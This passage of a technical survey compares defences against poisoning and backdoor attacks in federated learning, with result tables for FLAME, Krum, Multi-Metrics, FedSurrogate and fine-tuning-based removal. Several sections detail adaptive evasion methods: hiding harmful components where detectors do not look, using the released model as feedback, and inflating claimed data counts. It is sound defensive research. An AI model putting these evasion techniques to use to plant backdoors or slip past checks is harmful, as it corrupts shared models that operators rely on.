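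The same study found that FreqFed withstood two attacks separately but failed when half the attackers used one and half the other. Tests where all attackers behave identically, like those of FLAegis, may therefore overstate how well clustering works. The combined defence was also slower, taking 1.57 seconds on photographs compared with 0.25 for FreqFed alone, though the server could run the defence's component rules in parallel.

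### Backdoors in the BackFed benchmark

None of the FLAegis tests involved backdoors. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested many defences against backdoors under the same conditions. In its main test on photographs (CIFAR-10), the server picked 10 of 100 clients at random in each round, and 10 of the 100 were malicious. The attack began after the model had learned its task and lasted 300 rounds. Malicious clients added a trigger to 20 of every 64 training examples and knew neither the honest clients' updates nor the aggregation rule.

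The table gives the attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The fixed trigger is always the same small pattern, and the rare-input attack uses unusual images as triggers. A3FL and IBA optimize the trigger so that the model responds to it more easily.

| Defence | Fixed trigger | Rare inputs | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
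| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100% |
| MultiKrum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100% |
| FLDetector | 51.9% | 41.9% | 93.5% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |

FLAME, the full pipeline of clustering, clipping and noise described earlier, did worse than plain averaging against the first three attacks. Its detector caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates carrying the fixed trigger, and only 4.1% of the clients it excluded were malicious. At least 10% of all clients in those rounds were malicious, so filtering raised the malicious share among the accepted clients (own arithmetic). Clipping and noise did not make up for this. But the training settings may explain part of the gap. Dao and colleagues found that a backdoor takes hold more slowly when the server applies only a fraction of each update, and they used a low fraction only for defences that have such a setting.

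MultiKrum, used here as a detector, caught more than 80% of malicious updates under every attack on photographs. But Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server would not know. They also write that it reduced the rare-input attack's success rate to below 20%, although their table gives 35.4%. Krum did even better against backdoors that attackers inserted gradually. It failed when attackers enlarged their updates and submitted them all in the same round, because these updates resembled one another and Krum selected one. That attack succeeded 75.8% of the time against Krum and 0.8% of the time against the trimmed mean, which had done badly against the gradual attack.

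The rankings also changed with the data, so a detector's results on one dataset are weak evidence of how it will do on another. On handwriting, with 30 clients per round and a fixed trigger, MultiKrum's detection rate dropped from 83% to 26%, while FLAME's rose from 11.5% to 69%. At that rate FLAME would reduce the malicious share from 10% to about 6%, while also excluding roughly half the honest clients (own arithmetic). DeepSight, which inspects models for signs of a well-trained backdoor before clustering them, caught 94% of the attackers on handwriting and 10% on photographs.

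No robust rule or detector in the benchmark reliably stopped IBA. On photographs, its trigger worked on up to 60% of test images before the attackers sent any poisoned updates, because the optimized pattern resembled features that the model already associated with the target class. Excluding every malicious client would not remove this weakness, which comes from honest training.

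## How attackers adapt to a known pipeline

An attacker who has read the description of a pipeline can simulate it. Before sending anything, the attacker runs candidate updates through a copy of the detector and the aggregator, and keeps the most harmful one that gets through. In mathematical terms this is constrained optimisation:

choose the malicious updates that do the most harm to the new model, subject to two conditions: the detector accepts them, and the aggregator gives them weight.

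A backdoor attacker must also meet a third condition, which is to keep accuracy on ordinary inputs high. LIE and min-max, described earlier, address versions of this problem in which the attacker does not know the defence and keeps its updates within the spread of honest ones.

### When another stage helps

A stage in a pipeline helps only if it excludes updates that the other stages allow. Suppose the honest average is (1, 0) and the harm is the size of the second entry in the attacker's update. If the server only shortens updates to a length of at most 1, the attacker can send (0, 1) and cause a harm of 1. Adding a detector that excludes updates more than 60° away from the honest average lowers the maximum harm to 0.87, which the attacker reaches by sending (0.5, 0.87). A third stage that excludes updates more than a distance of 1 from the honest average doesn't lower it further, because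 (0.5, 0.87) lies exactly at that distance. Tightening the third limit to 0.5 would lower the maximum harm to 0.48, but it would also exclude every honest client that differs from the average by more than 0.5 (own arithmetic).

Honest clients' updates vary widely on non-IID data, so the server must accept a wide range of updates, and attackers can send malicious updates anywhere within that range. Attackers can also change the range, because most detectors judge each client by comparing it with the others.

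### Attacks on FLAME and FLDetector

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, turned the attacker's problem into a search for one number. The attackers start with a poisoned update that would plant the backdoor and an honest reference update, and mix the two:

malicious update = poisoned update + γ × (honest update − poisoned update).

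Attackers adjust their update with a parameter γ, which ranges from the full attack at γ = 0 to a harmless honest update at γ = 1. They look for the smallest γ that passes the defence.

To get past FLAME, which clusters updates, clips them and adds noise, a malicious update must be short enough to escape clipping, and its cosine distance from any honest update must not exceed the greatest cosine distance between two honest updates. Attackers who do not know that the server uses FLAME apply the same limit to Euclidean distance instead. Attackers who cannot see the honest updates train on their own clean data and use the resulting updates as a substitute.

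The table shows attack success rates against FLAME. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each malicious client trains on a different piece of the trigger, does not adapt to the defense.

| Dataset | Malicious clients | DBA | Attackers know FLAME and the honest updates | Attackers know neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2% | 2% | 61% | 43% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10% | 1% | 95% | 77% |
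| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 2% | 3% | 65% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10% | 18% | 79% | 54% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 2% | 20% | 64% | 51% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 10% | 31% | 92% | 82% |

Ordinary accuracy stayed within three points of its no-attack value in all the adaptive attacks shown, so an operator would probably have noticed nothing. The gap between DBA and the other columns may overstate the effect of adapting, because the adaptive attackers also use a different base attack, which calculates the update needed to overwrite the global model. Still, attackers who knew neither FLAME nor the honest updates got the model to classify about half the triggered inputs as they wanted, with only 2% of the clients.

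FLDetector was harder to model because it uses clients' past updates as well as their current ones. Yang and colleagues therefore tested it only against the version of the attack that requires no knowledge of the defence or the honest updates. With 10% of clients malicious, the attack succeeded on 99% of triggered inputs in the clothing task, 72% in the photograph task and 63% in the handwriting task. With 30% malicious, it succeeded on 99%, 89% and 90%. The attack may have succeeded because malicious updates built the same way every round change about as predictably as honest ones.

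These figures show that FLDetector failed, but not that adaptation was the reason, because Yang and colleagues report no results for an ordinary attack on FLDetector to compare with. In the BackFed benchmark, ordinary backdoor attacks were almost as successful against FLDetector as against plain averaging.

Some constraints held even against fully informed attackers. One rule in the study has each client smooth its updates over several rounds, then averages the n − f smoothed updates that lie closest together. On the clothing dataset, fully informed attackers succeeded against this rule only 1% of the time when 10% of clients were malicious, but 99% of the time when 20% were.

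Centered clipping shortens any update that exceeds a length limit, so attackers who know the limit send updates exactly that long, pointing away from the honest ones. With a limit of 10 and 10% of clients malicious, accuracy on photographs fell from 66% to 11%. Lowering the limit to 0.1 made the same attack nearly harmless on clothing images, but the photograph model then reached only 12% accuracy even without attackers.

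### An attacker who sees every honest update

Fenaux and colleagues tested defences against the all-knowing attacker described earlier. In each experiment, they trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, and they averaged the results over three runs. A defence counts as broken if the attack succeeds on at least half of the triggered inputs.

| Defence | Fewest malicious clients that break it | Attack success at that number | Attack success with 8 malicious clients |
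|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain average) | 1 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 100.0% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 98.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 99.3% |

An attacker can defeat norm clipping, which caps the length of every update, simply by scaling its own update to exactly the maximum. A single client in 20 doing this in every round is enough, and Fenaux and colleagues found no limit that stopped the attack and still let the model learn properly.

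Against Krum, the attackers all send the same update, so their distances to one another are zero. They move this update from the malicious target towards the honest average until Krum selects it. A short calculation suggests why one attacker can succeed. If honest updates differ from their average in independent directions, the squared distance between any two of them is about 2V, where V is the variance of the honest updates. If the malicious update is at distance a from the average, in another independent direction, its squared distance from each honest update is about V + a². Krum therefore selects the malicious update when a² is less than V, meaning that it is closer to the average than a typical honest update is (own arithmetic). Krum uses the selected update as the result, whereas an average of 20 updates would divide the attacker's contribution by 20.

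Median-of-means, like bucketing followed by a median, combines the averages of random groups. Here the attackers send extremely long updates, which ruin the averages of the groups they land in. However far out a ruined average lies, it shifts the median only to a neighbouring value. Suppose five groups would have averaged −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for each weight, and an attacker pushes one of them far upwards. The median moves from 0 to 1 if the ruined group was one of the lower three, and stays at 0 otherwise, so it moves 0.6 on average. Over a million weights, the result moves about 600 in the attacker's chosen direction (own arithmetic). Repeating the random grouping ten times and averaging the medians made no real difference in the tests.

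To get past FLAME, an attack had to stay at a small angle to the accepted cluster, send updates as large as the clipping limit allowed, and make the backdoor strong enough to survive the noise. Two attackers barely managed this, reaching 56%, compared with 99.8% for two attackers against median-of-means. FLAME's three parts therefore weakened a small attack more than median-of-means did, but made little difference against eight attackers. Fenaux and colleagues explain that clustering stops large angles, clipping stops large updates, and noise stops attacks by only a few clients, which leaves small deviations sent by many clients at once. As in the three-stage example, such updates satisfy all the constraints together.

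The number of attackers needed also depends on the data. On non-IID photographs, FLAME failed with four malicious clients and Multi-Metrics with two, the reverse of their order in the table. On handwritten digits, FLAME did not fail until there were eight, perhaps because a simple task and a smaller network leave less room to hide a backdoor. Krum failed with one malicious client in every case.

An adaptive attack can succeed far more often than ordinary attacks against the same defense. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) also trained an 18-layer network on non-IID photographs with 20 clients, four of them malicious. Against FLAME, three published attacks succeeded on at most 2.1% of triggered inputs. The adaptive attack of Fenaux and colleagues succeeded on at least half, with the same number of attackers and the same method of making the data non-IID. The training settings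 differ between the studies, and only the adaptive attacker could see the honest updates, so adaptation to FLAME may not explain all of the gap.

Fenaux and colleagues designed attacks on 13 defences but tested only seven. Those seven include two that are not in the table: a variant of median-of-means and a method that cleans the combined model afterwards. Two of the six untested attacks target combinations that include a part the tests had already broken, or one that relies on the same principle as a broken part. The other four target recent detectors that they expect to fail in the same way as Krum and Multi-Metrics. They may be right, but those detectors use different signals, such as how a model behaves when the server tries to make it unlearn its task. Until someone runs the untested attacks, they show only that the defences are plausibly vulnerable.

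### Hiding harm where the detector does not look

A detector that summarises updates does not examine all of their content. SignGuard, for instance, checks an update's length and counts its signs. The updates (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same length and sign counts, but they change the model differently (own arithmetic). Attackers can put harmful changes in whatever the summary omits, because the server then combines the complete updates.

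Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, tested this kind of attack on their own detector. EnCAgg finds the two directions in which the updates differ most and ignores all the others. It groups the clients by their positions in those two directions, using a few clients known to be honest to decide which group to trust. The adaptive attackers know this and build their updates from three parts:

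malicious update = honest update + visible part + hidden part.

The visible part of the update keeps it inside the trusted group. The hidden part is perpendicular to both directions the detector examines, so it barely changes the update's position along them, but it still enters the final average.

With 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg reached 94.7% accuracy under this attack, while the seven other methods tested scored between 69.7% and 76.1%, with plain averaging falling to 73.1%. With 10% malicious, plain averaging still reached 95.5% and EnCAgg 97.5%, so the attack was too weak at that share to show which defences work. Zhang, Yang and colleagues do not say which dataset they used for this test.

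They attribute the result to a trade-off between harm and concealment, and the earlier inequality for spectral filtering supports this explanation. If the attackers all push hard in the same hidden direction, the updates will vary widely along it, and the detector will choose it as one of the two directions it examines. To stay hidden, the attackers must keep the variance in their direction below λ, the smaller of the variances in those two directions. The attack can then move the average by at most √(ελ/(1 − ε)), where ε is the malicious share. That is 0.33√λ when 10% of clients are malicious and 1.22√λ when 60% are (own arithmetic).

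This limit is useful only if λ is small. On non-IID data, honest clients may differ strongly in several directions, which makes λ large and gives attackers more room. The limit also covers only a single round, and attackers can push in the same direction again in the next one. EnCAgg's good result with 60% malicious clients also depends on having clients known to be honest. When most clients are malicious, a detector that treats the majority as honest would select the attackers, however it examined the updates.

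### Learning from the released model

Attackers can also adapt without knowing the pipeline, because the server has to send the new model back to the clients. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attack that uses this model as feedback. The attacker tests the model on triggered inputs for traces of the backdoor. If there are any, the server probably included the last malicious update; otherwise, the server probably excluded or suppressed it.

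Measuring the attack success rate directly would reveal only a backdoor that already works. To find fainter traces, the attacker trains several small sets of models at home, some with the backdoor and some without, and teaches a classifier to tell their outputs apart. The classifier gives the released model a score v between 0 and 1, where 1 means clear traces. The attacker then trains its next update to minimise

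backdoor loss + (1 − average v over recent rounds) × distance from the current global model.

If v has averaged 0.2, the distance has a weight of 0.8, so the next update stays close to the current model and carries less of the backdoor. If the average rises to 0.9, the weight drops to 0.1, and the next update can move further from the model and carry more of the backdoor (own arithmetic).

In the tests, one of ten clients was malicious, all ten took part in every round, and the data was identically distributed. The table gives attack success rates for an ordinary backdoor and for the adaptive attack.

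| Defence | Clothing: ordinary | Clothing: adaptive | Photographs: ordinary | Photographs: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.1% | 100% |
| MultiKrum | 0.4% | 99.2% | 1.4% | 83.0% |
| AlignIns | 0.2% | 98.4% | 2.5% | 33.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 24.3% | 20.4% | 18.4% | 29.4% |

AlignIns is a pipeline that excludes updates whose direction or signs differ from the others', then clips the remaining ones before averaging. On clothing images, clipping gave almost no protection once the attacker had passed the exclusion stage. On photographs, the attack succeeded a third of the time, compared with 50.6% for an ordinary backdoor against plain averaging.

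Krum and MultiKrum did worse than plain averaging on photographs. Plain averaging gives each of ten clients a tenth of the weight. MultiKrum averaged only three updates in this test, so an attacker it selected had a third of the weight, while Krum uses a single update, so an attacker it selected had all the weight (own arithmetic). The median never selects a client's whole update, so an attacker gains much less by getting past it. But it was also the weakest of the four against the ordinary attack.

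McGaughey and colleagues tried three ways of measuring distance and report the best one for each defence, which an attacker who didn't know the defence could not choose. Against Krum on photographs, for example, an attacker who used cosine similarity succeeded only 2.5% of the time. But a blend of squared and absolute distance, also among the three, gives the table's photograph figures for the first three defences and 27.4% for the median, so an attacker who used it throughout would have lost little.

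A server cannot withhold this feedback, since clients need the current model to train, but it can make the feedback less useful by drawing a few clients at random from a large population. The attacker then takes part rarely, and the effects of its last update may fade before it can send another. But a rogue member of a ten-bank federation would have conditions much like those in the test.

### Making honest clients look worse

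When a detector ranks clients against one another, an attacker can improve its own rank by worsening everyone else's. In the earlier example of two cooperating attackers, one improved its partner's rank by moving the average to the partner's update.

Fenaux and colleagues used a subtler version to break Multi-Metrics. That detector compares every pair of clients using two distance measures and cosine similarity, combines the results into one score per client, and accepts the 30% of clients with the lowest scores. The attackers train their updates to plant the backdoor while lowering their own scores and raising those of honest clients. With 20 clients, the server accepts only six, so the attackers need to displace only a few honest clients to gain a large share of the average.

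Attackers may not need many accepted clients to control the result. Multi-Metrics weights each accepted client by the number of training examples it claims to have, and the server cannot check the claim. If five accepted honest clients report 2,400 examples each and one accepted attacker reports a million, the attacker has 99% of the weight (own arithmetic). The detector has then removed 14 clients, and the aggregate is still almost entirely the attacker's update. Giving every accepted client equal weight would prevent this.

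FLDetector may have a related weakness, since it divides each client's prediction error by the sum of all clients' errors. Suppose eight honest clients each have an error of 1, one attacker has an error of 5, and a second attacker deliberately produces an error of 1,000. The scores are then about 0.001 for each honest client, 0.005 for the first attacker and 0.99 for the second. Splitting the clients into two groups by score leaves the second attacker alone in one group (own arithmetic). The server removes the second attacker and restarts training with the first still present. Fenaux and colleagues tested score shifting only on Multi-Metrics, so this example is hypothetical.

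### Whether passing several tests weakens the attack

Defenders reply that each additional test forces the attacker to do less harm. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) built their detector, MESAS, on this idea in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*. MESAS applies six measures to each update in turn. They chose measures that affect one another, so an attacker who improves one tends to worsen another. They call the result an "adversarial dilemma", in which any update harmful enough for the attacker's purposes fails at least one test.

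Krauß and Dmitrienko also made their test attackers stronger than most. An attacker who trains an update to satisfy several measures at once adds a penalty for each, and these penalties can differ greatly in size. In their example, the main task has a loss of 10, the first penalty is 1 and the second is 0.0001. The second penalty would have almost no effect on training, so the detector would catch the attacker on that measure. Their attacker therefore multiplies the penalties by 10 and 100,000 (own arithmetic), so that both start at the same size as the main-task loss. Krauß and Dmitrienko report that such attackers got past all nine earlier defences in their tests, while MESAS consistently detected them across nine backdoors and three datasets.

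Conflicting measures can limit the harm in a round, but they rarely reduce it to zero. A detector that accepts an honest update and tolerates small differences from it will also accept a version that leans slightly towards the attacker's target. Whether this matters depends on how quickly honest training undoes it. Suppose the attackers add 0.05 of movement towards a backdoor in each round. The accumulated movement levels off at 0.25 if honest training removes 20% of it per round, but at 2.5 if honest training removes only 2% (own arithmetic). Honest clients have no triggered examples, so the slower rate may be more realistic for backdoors.

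Defences often weakened the attacks that got past them, which partly supports the defenders' reply. FLAME held two attackers to 56%, while one attacker reached 99.6% without a defence. AlignIns held the adaptive attack on photographs to 34%. However, FLAME and Multi-Metrics did little to weaken attacks when eight in 20 clients were attackers, and AlignIns had almost no effect on the adaptive attack on images of clothing.

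No independent test has shown whether MESAS does better. Fenaux and colleagues regard it as similar to Multi-Metrics and expect an attacker who sees the honest updates to defeat it in the same way, but they did not test this because its code is not public. In the original MESAS tests, the attackers knew the server's code but had to estimate the honest updates by training on their own data. The evidence that MESAS resists adaptive attackers therefore comes from its designers' own tests and covers only this weaker attacker.

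In each round of FedSurrogate, a defence by Abacha and colleagues, the server finds the layers of the model on which clients disagree most and groups the clients by their updates to those layers. A second test uses each client's record from past rounds to catch attackers that the first test missed and to readmit honest clients that it wrongly flagged. The server keeps the remaining suspects, but replaces their suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted client and gives the result a lower weight.

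Abacha and colleagues tested three attacks built to evade this kind of inspection, with 4 malicious clients in 20 and non-IID data. The attackers knew the pipeline but could not see the honest updates. The first attack poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor. The second keeps the direction of each layer's change close to that of an honest update. The third does the same but poisons only the few layers that look most honest.

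| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack success | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison in the most important layers | 1.1% | 95.5% | 16.4% |
| Honest-looking direction | 1.3% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Honest-looking layers only | 2.5% | 99.8% | 3.1% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, no attack succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. These results are strong, but they do not demonstrate a trade-off between evading detection and doing harm. Abacha and colleagues argue that the third attack's method of evasion limits the harm it can do, but the server caught 99.8% of those attackers, so they hardly evaded it. To show that evasion weakens an attack, a test needs attackers who pass the detector and then fail to do harm. It also needs the success rate of the same attacks against plain averaging, which is missing here, so some of them might have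 been weak against any server.

The attackers imitated the direction of honest updates but did not adapt to the record of past rounds, which Abacha and colleagues credit with catching them. That record is a simple average, so a client that behaves honestly for 50 rounds and then attacks for ten still has a record that is five-sixths honest (own arithmetic). The second test might therefore readmit the client after the first one flags it. An attacker with full knowledge of the pipeline would probably try this.

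Attackers can defeat FedSurrogate without adapting to it if they control enough clients. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary backdoor attack succeeded less than 1.6% of the time when up to 35% of clients were malicious, but 15% of the time at 40% and 75% at 45%. Accuracy stayed at about 85% even then.

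## When a second stage covers what the first one misses

If the two stages fail independently, a detector that misses 10% of attacks and a robust aggregator that fails to contain 10% will together let through only 1%. But a detector and an aggregator that both judge updates by their distance from the majority tend to fail against the same attacks, so more than 1% will probably get past both.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

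Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, studied this problem for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. Some attacks are harder to spot than others, so each system has a different miss rate for each attack. For an attack drawn at random,

P(both miss it) = Q₁ × Q₂ + covariance,

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the two average miss rates. The covariance is positive when the attacks that one system tends to miss are also hard for the other, and negative when each is strong where the other is weak. In some experiments with separately developed versions of the same software, the covariance was far larger than the product.

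In the example below, half of all attacks are crude and half are subtle. Each of the three stages either stops an attack or misses it, and each misses 30% of attacks on average.

| Stage | Misses crude attacks | Misses subtle attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Detector based on distance | 5% | 55% |
| Aggregator based on distance | 5% | 55% |
| Stage with the opposite weakness | 55% | 5% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives 9% for any pair. If the stages fail independently within each kind of attack, the detector and the aggregator together miss 15.3% of attacks, while the detector and the opposite stage miss 2.8%. An attacker who knows the defence will choose the kind of attack that works best. Sending only subtle attacks raises the success rate against the detector and the aggregator to 30.3%, but leaves it at 2.8% against the detector and the opposite stage (own arithmetic).

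Even within each kind of attack, independence between the stages is a strong assumption when attackers can simulate both. Littlewood and Strigini give a bound that does not require independence. Both stages miss a given kind of attack at most as often as the better stage misses it alone. The bound is 5% for the complementary pair and 30% for the similar pair, which is no better than one stage (own arithmetic). They recommend tailored diversity, in which each layer is strongest against the threats most likely to get through the others.

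A detector and a robust rule can differ more than they do in this example. Under the mimic attack on FLAegis, the Fourier-based rule limited the influence of many attackers that the detector had accepted, perhaps because the rule treats each weight separately while the detector compares whole models. But neither stage stops an update that lies well inside the spread of honest updates in every respect.

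### The Hammer and Anvil theory

Fenaux and colleagues propose a theory of which stages complement each other against backdoors. They order attacks by a single number, the distance between the average honest and the average malicious update:

δ = ‖expected honest average − expected malicious average‖.

Detection and robust aggregation (the anvil) work best when δ is large. Removal (the hammer) works best when δ is small. To remove a backdoor, the server fine-tunes the combined model, meaning that it trains it further on a small clean dataset of its own:

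new model = (1 − γ) × combined model + γ × fine-tuned model,

with γ between 0 and 1. The theory has three propositions:

- The larger δ is, the better detection and robust aggregation work. Fenaux and colleagues infer that each such defence has a threshold δ₁ above which it stops every backdoor. They also infer that any of these defences that allows the model to learn must let through backdoors with a small enough δ.
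- The smaller δ is, the closer fine-tuning brings the model to one trained only on clean data. Each removal method therefore has a threshold δ₂ below which it removes every backdoor, and backdoors with a large enough δ survive it.
- If an attack is optimal against a detector or robust rule, it remains optimal when the server adds a removal stage.

With both kinds of defence in place, an attacker can succeed only if δ lies between δ₂ and δ₁. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that for some pair of defences δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁, which would leave no value of δ at which the attacker could succeed.

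Suppose δ is the shift a backdoor causes in the combined model, and the backdoor works only if a shift of more than 1 remains. If the fine-tuned model is free of the backdoor and γ = 0.8, fine-tuning leaves a fifth of the shift, so it removes any backdoor with δ up to 5. With a detector that stops everything above 8, backdoors between 5 and 8 survive both stages. With one that stops everything above 3, none do. Chaining the two detectors without fine-tuning lets through everything up to 3, the same as using the stricter detector alone (own arithmetic). Under the theory, pipelines like FLAME have this weakness.

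### Steps that are argued informally

Fenaux and colleagues support the propositions with verbal arguments, not proofs. For the first, they argue that honest updates outnumber malicious ones, so a distant update looks like an outlier, and that robust rules cap the influence of any update. A cap stops the harm from growing with δ, but the backdoor may still succeed.

Their own attacks are counterexamples to the inference that every such defence has a threshold δ₁. The single-client attack on norm clipping would also work with a much larger δ, because the server would shorten longer updates to the same length. The attack on median-of-means already relies on extremely long updates.

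The second proposition relies on the intuition that a larger change takes more training to undo, and that this extra training puts ordinary accuracy at greater risk. Size is probably not the only factor. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which does not involve federated learning, a hidden backdoor still succeeded more than 99% of the time in two of three network types after fine-tuning on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 photographs. In the third, an 18-layer network of the kind Fenaux and colleagues used for photographs, the success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3%.

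The third proposition matters most for the tests because it is the reason for attacking the combined defences with methods designed only for the first stage. It assumes that a backdoor's survival depends only on δ. But an attacker who simulated the fine-tuning could search among updates with the same δ for the one that fine-tuning erases least. The attack on Multi-Metrics also trains the malicious updates to lower their suspicion scores, rather than to make δ as large as the detector allows.

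### Combined defences on CIFAR-10

The removal stage builds on Super-Fine-Tuning, a method that cleans centrally trained models by varying the size of the training steps on a schedule. On federated models, its large early steps often destroyed the weights, so Fenaux and colleagues limited the length of each gradient. The larger steps still disturb the weights more than honest clients' ordinary training does, which may help explain why fine-tuning can remove a backdoor that ordinary training leaves in place, even though neither uses triggered examples.

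Fine-tuning alone failed against a single malicious client in 20, which reached 87% attack success by enlarging its updates. The next table shows how fine-tuning performed when the server combined it with other defences against the attacker who sees every honest update. As before, a defence counts as broken at 50% attack success.

| First stage | Fewest attackers that break it alone | Fewest with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
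|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | not broken by 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | not broken by 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | not broken by 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The last two columns show results with eight attackers in the first three rows, and with the number of attackers that broke the defence in the other rows. Fine-tuning greatly improves the first three defences, since eight attackers reached at least 98% against each of them without it.

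Norm clipping and median-of-means probably failed because they let attackers move the combined model too far. Under norm clipping, each additional attacker increases the possible shift, and under median-of-means, small shifts in many weights add up. A robust rule that precedes fine-tuning therefore has to keep the total shift small enough for fine-tuning to undo.

The three successful combinations also worked with eight attackers on non-IID photographs, where attack success was between 12.6% and 37.9%, and on handwritten digits, where it was between 11.7% and 37.1%. Three published attacks that do not adapt to the defence had a success rate of only about 4% on photographs. A fourth, which tries to replace the whole model, had a success rate of 21.7% against Krum with fine-tuning and less than 4% against the other two combinations.

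Fenaux and colleagues call these combinations "undefeated", but that depends on the 50% threshold. An operator of a face-recognition lock would be unlikely to accept a trigger that works a third of the time. With a threshold of 25%, only FLAME with fine-tuning would have passed all three tests against adaptive attackers. The results are averages over three runs, so the difference between 26.9% and 25% means little, but Multi-Metrics exceeded 35% every time.

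The experiments support adding fine-tuning more strongly than they support the whole theory. FLAME shows that several limits on large deviations can fail together. But Fenaux and colleagues did not test combinations such as Krum with a second detector in place of fine-tuning, which would show directly whether the type of added stage matters.

### What fine-tuning costs

The clean dataset contained 2,000 photographs, 4% of the training data and slightly less than the average client's 2,400. It could come from a trusted client, public data or users who opt in. Using more than 4% brought almost no further benefit. With a much larger dataset, the server could also train its own model, which would undermine the reason for federated learning.

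With eight attackers, fine-tuning reduced accuracy by 5.2 points for FLAME and 3.9 for Krum, and raised it by about a point for Multi-Metrics. The three combinations were 5 to 10 points less accurate (own arithmetic) than plain averaging under attack, which reached 84.6%. On non-IID photographs they reached only 70% to 74%. Fenaux and colleagues call the loss minimal, but an operator who considers an attack unlikely may disagree.

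The server also has to decide when to stop, and it can't measure attack success because it doesn't know the trigger. Fenaux and colleagues ran 100 passes over the clean data and kept the version of the model with the highest ordinary accuracy. In all 12 combinations of defence and number of attackers they examined, attack success for that version was also below the 50% threshold.

Training on more clean data may not remove some backdoors. The optimized IBA trigger in the BackFed tests exploits features that the model learns from honest data, and there is no obvious reason why more clean data would remove those features. Dao and colleagues conclude that aggregation rules would need to make the model itself more resistant to such triggers, which none of the rules they tested is designed to do.

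### Whether the theory extends to untargeted attacks

Hammer and Anvil is a theory of backdoors, and Fenaux and colleagues did not test it against attacks on general accuracy. The case for detecting large deviations easily applies to these attacks too. Small deviations are less dangerous than in a backdoor attack because honest clients' training tends to correct errors on ordinary inputs, though non-IID data still gives attackers more room to deviate.

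Fine-tuning can repair untargeted damage, at least on an easy task. *FedRecover* (2022) tested it on handwritten digits after 20 of 100 clients had attacked in every round, either to lower accuracy or to plant a backdoor. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 clean examples to nearly match the paper's own recovery method. It left many more errors when the clean dataset had different proportions of the ten digits than the training data. A small dataset is even less likely to restore what the model should have learned from clients with rare data.

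After a detector has identified attackers, the recovery method in *FedRecover* repeats the training without them and needs no clean dataset. The server uses stored updates to estimate what the remaining clients would now send. It asks for real updates only in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five, and when an estimate looks abnormal. Without abnormal estimates, each client would compute about 223 updates instead of 2,000 (own arithmetic). The method still matched complete retraining when the detector had missed up to half the attackers. The exception was plain averaging, where it did not match retraining once the detector had missed 40% or more. Complete retraining is also imperfect when the detector misses attackers, because they keep attacking during it.

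Clients can also fine-tune for themselves, combining what they learn from their own data with what they learn from others. In *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024) derive conditions under which full collaboration is strictly worse than this mixture, and show how much to reduce collaboration as the data becomes more varied or attackers more numerous.

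Suppose a client estimates a quantity with an expected squared error of 4, the shared estimate has an error of 1, and the two errors are unrelated. The best mixture gives the shared estimate 80% of the weight and has an error of 0.8. If attackers raise the shared estimate's error to 16, its best weight falls to 20% and the mixture's error rises to 3.2 (own arithmetic). The client needs no trusted server data, but it has to judge how reliable the shared model is.

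### Checking the data instead of the update

A second stage can also complement the first by checking something different. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies water plants that jointly train a model to recognize attacks on their equipment. A malicious plant can add recordings of an attack to its training data as if they showed normal operation, which teaches the shared model to ignore that attack.

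Before accepting an update, their system checks whether the plant's data is physically possible. A tank's level must change in line with the water flowing in and out, and a running pump must produce its usual flow. The system learns these relations from a clean record, which is about 39 hours long for the main testbed by my calculation. It sets the tolerance for each relation at 1.5 times the deviation that 99.9% of clean measurements stay within. It rejects a batch if more than 1% of the rows break any relation.

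Nijsse and colleagues designed a zero-knowledge proof to protect the plants' data. This is a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. A plant commits to 1,024 rows, the server picks 32 at random, and the plant proves that at most one of them breaks a relation. This takes the plant 12 seconds.

In the main tests, three of ten clients were malicious. The physical check rejected all their batches when they poisoned their data, but admitted all of them when they trained on honest data and tampered with the update afterwards. The harm from this tampering depended entirely on the aggregation rule. The table shows how many percentage points of recall the model lost on the targeted attacks without the physical check. Recall is the share of attack measurements that the model flags.

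| Rule | Updates from poisoned data accepted | Points lost to poisoned data | Points lost to tampered updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 100% | 6.0 to 8.6 | 7.1 (reversed), 8.8 (enlarged) |
| Median | 100% | 4.2 to 6.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Trimmed mean | 34% | 1.4 to 5.3 | 4 to 7 |
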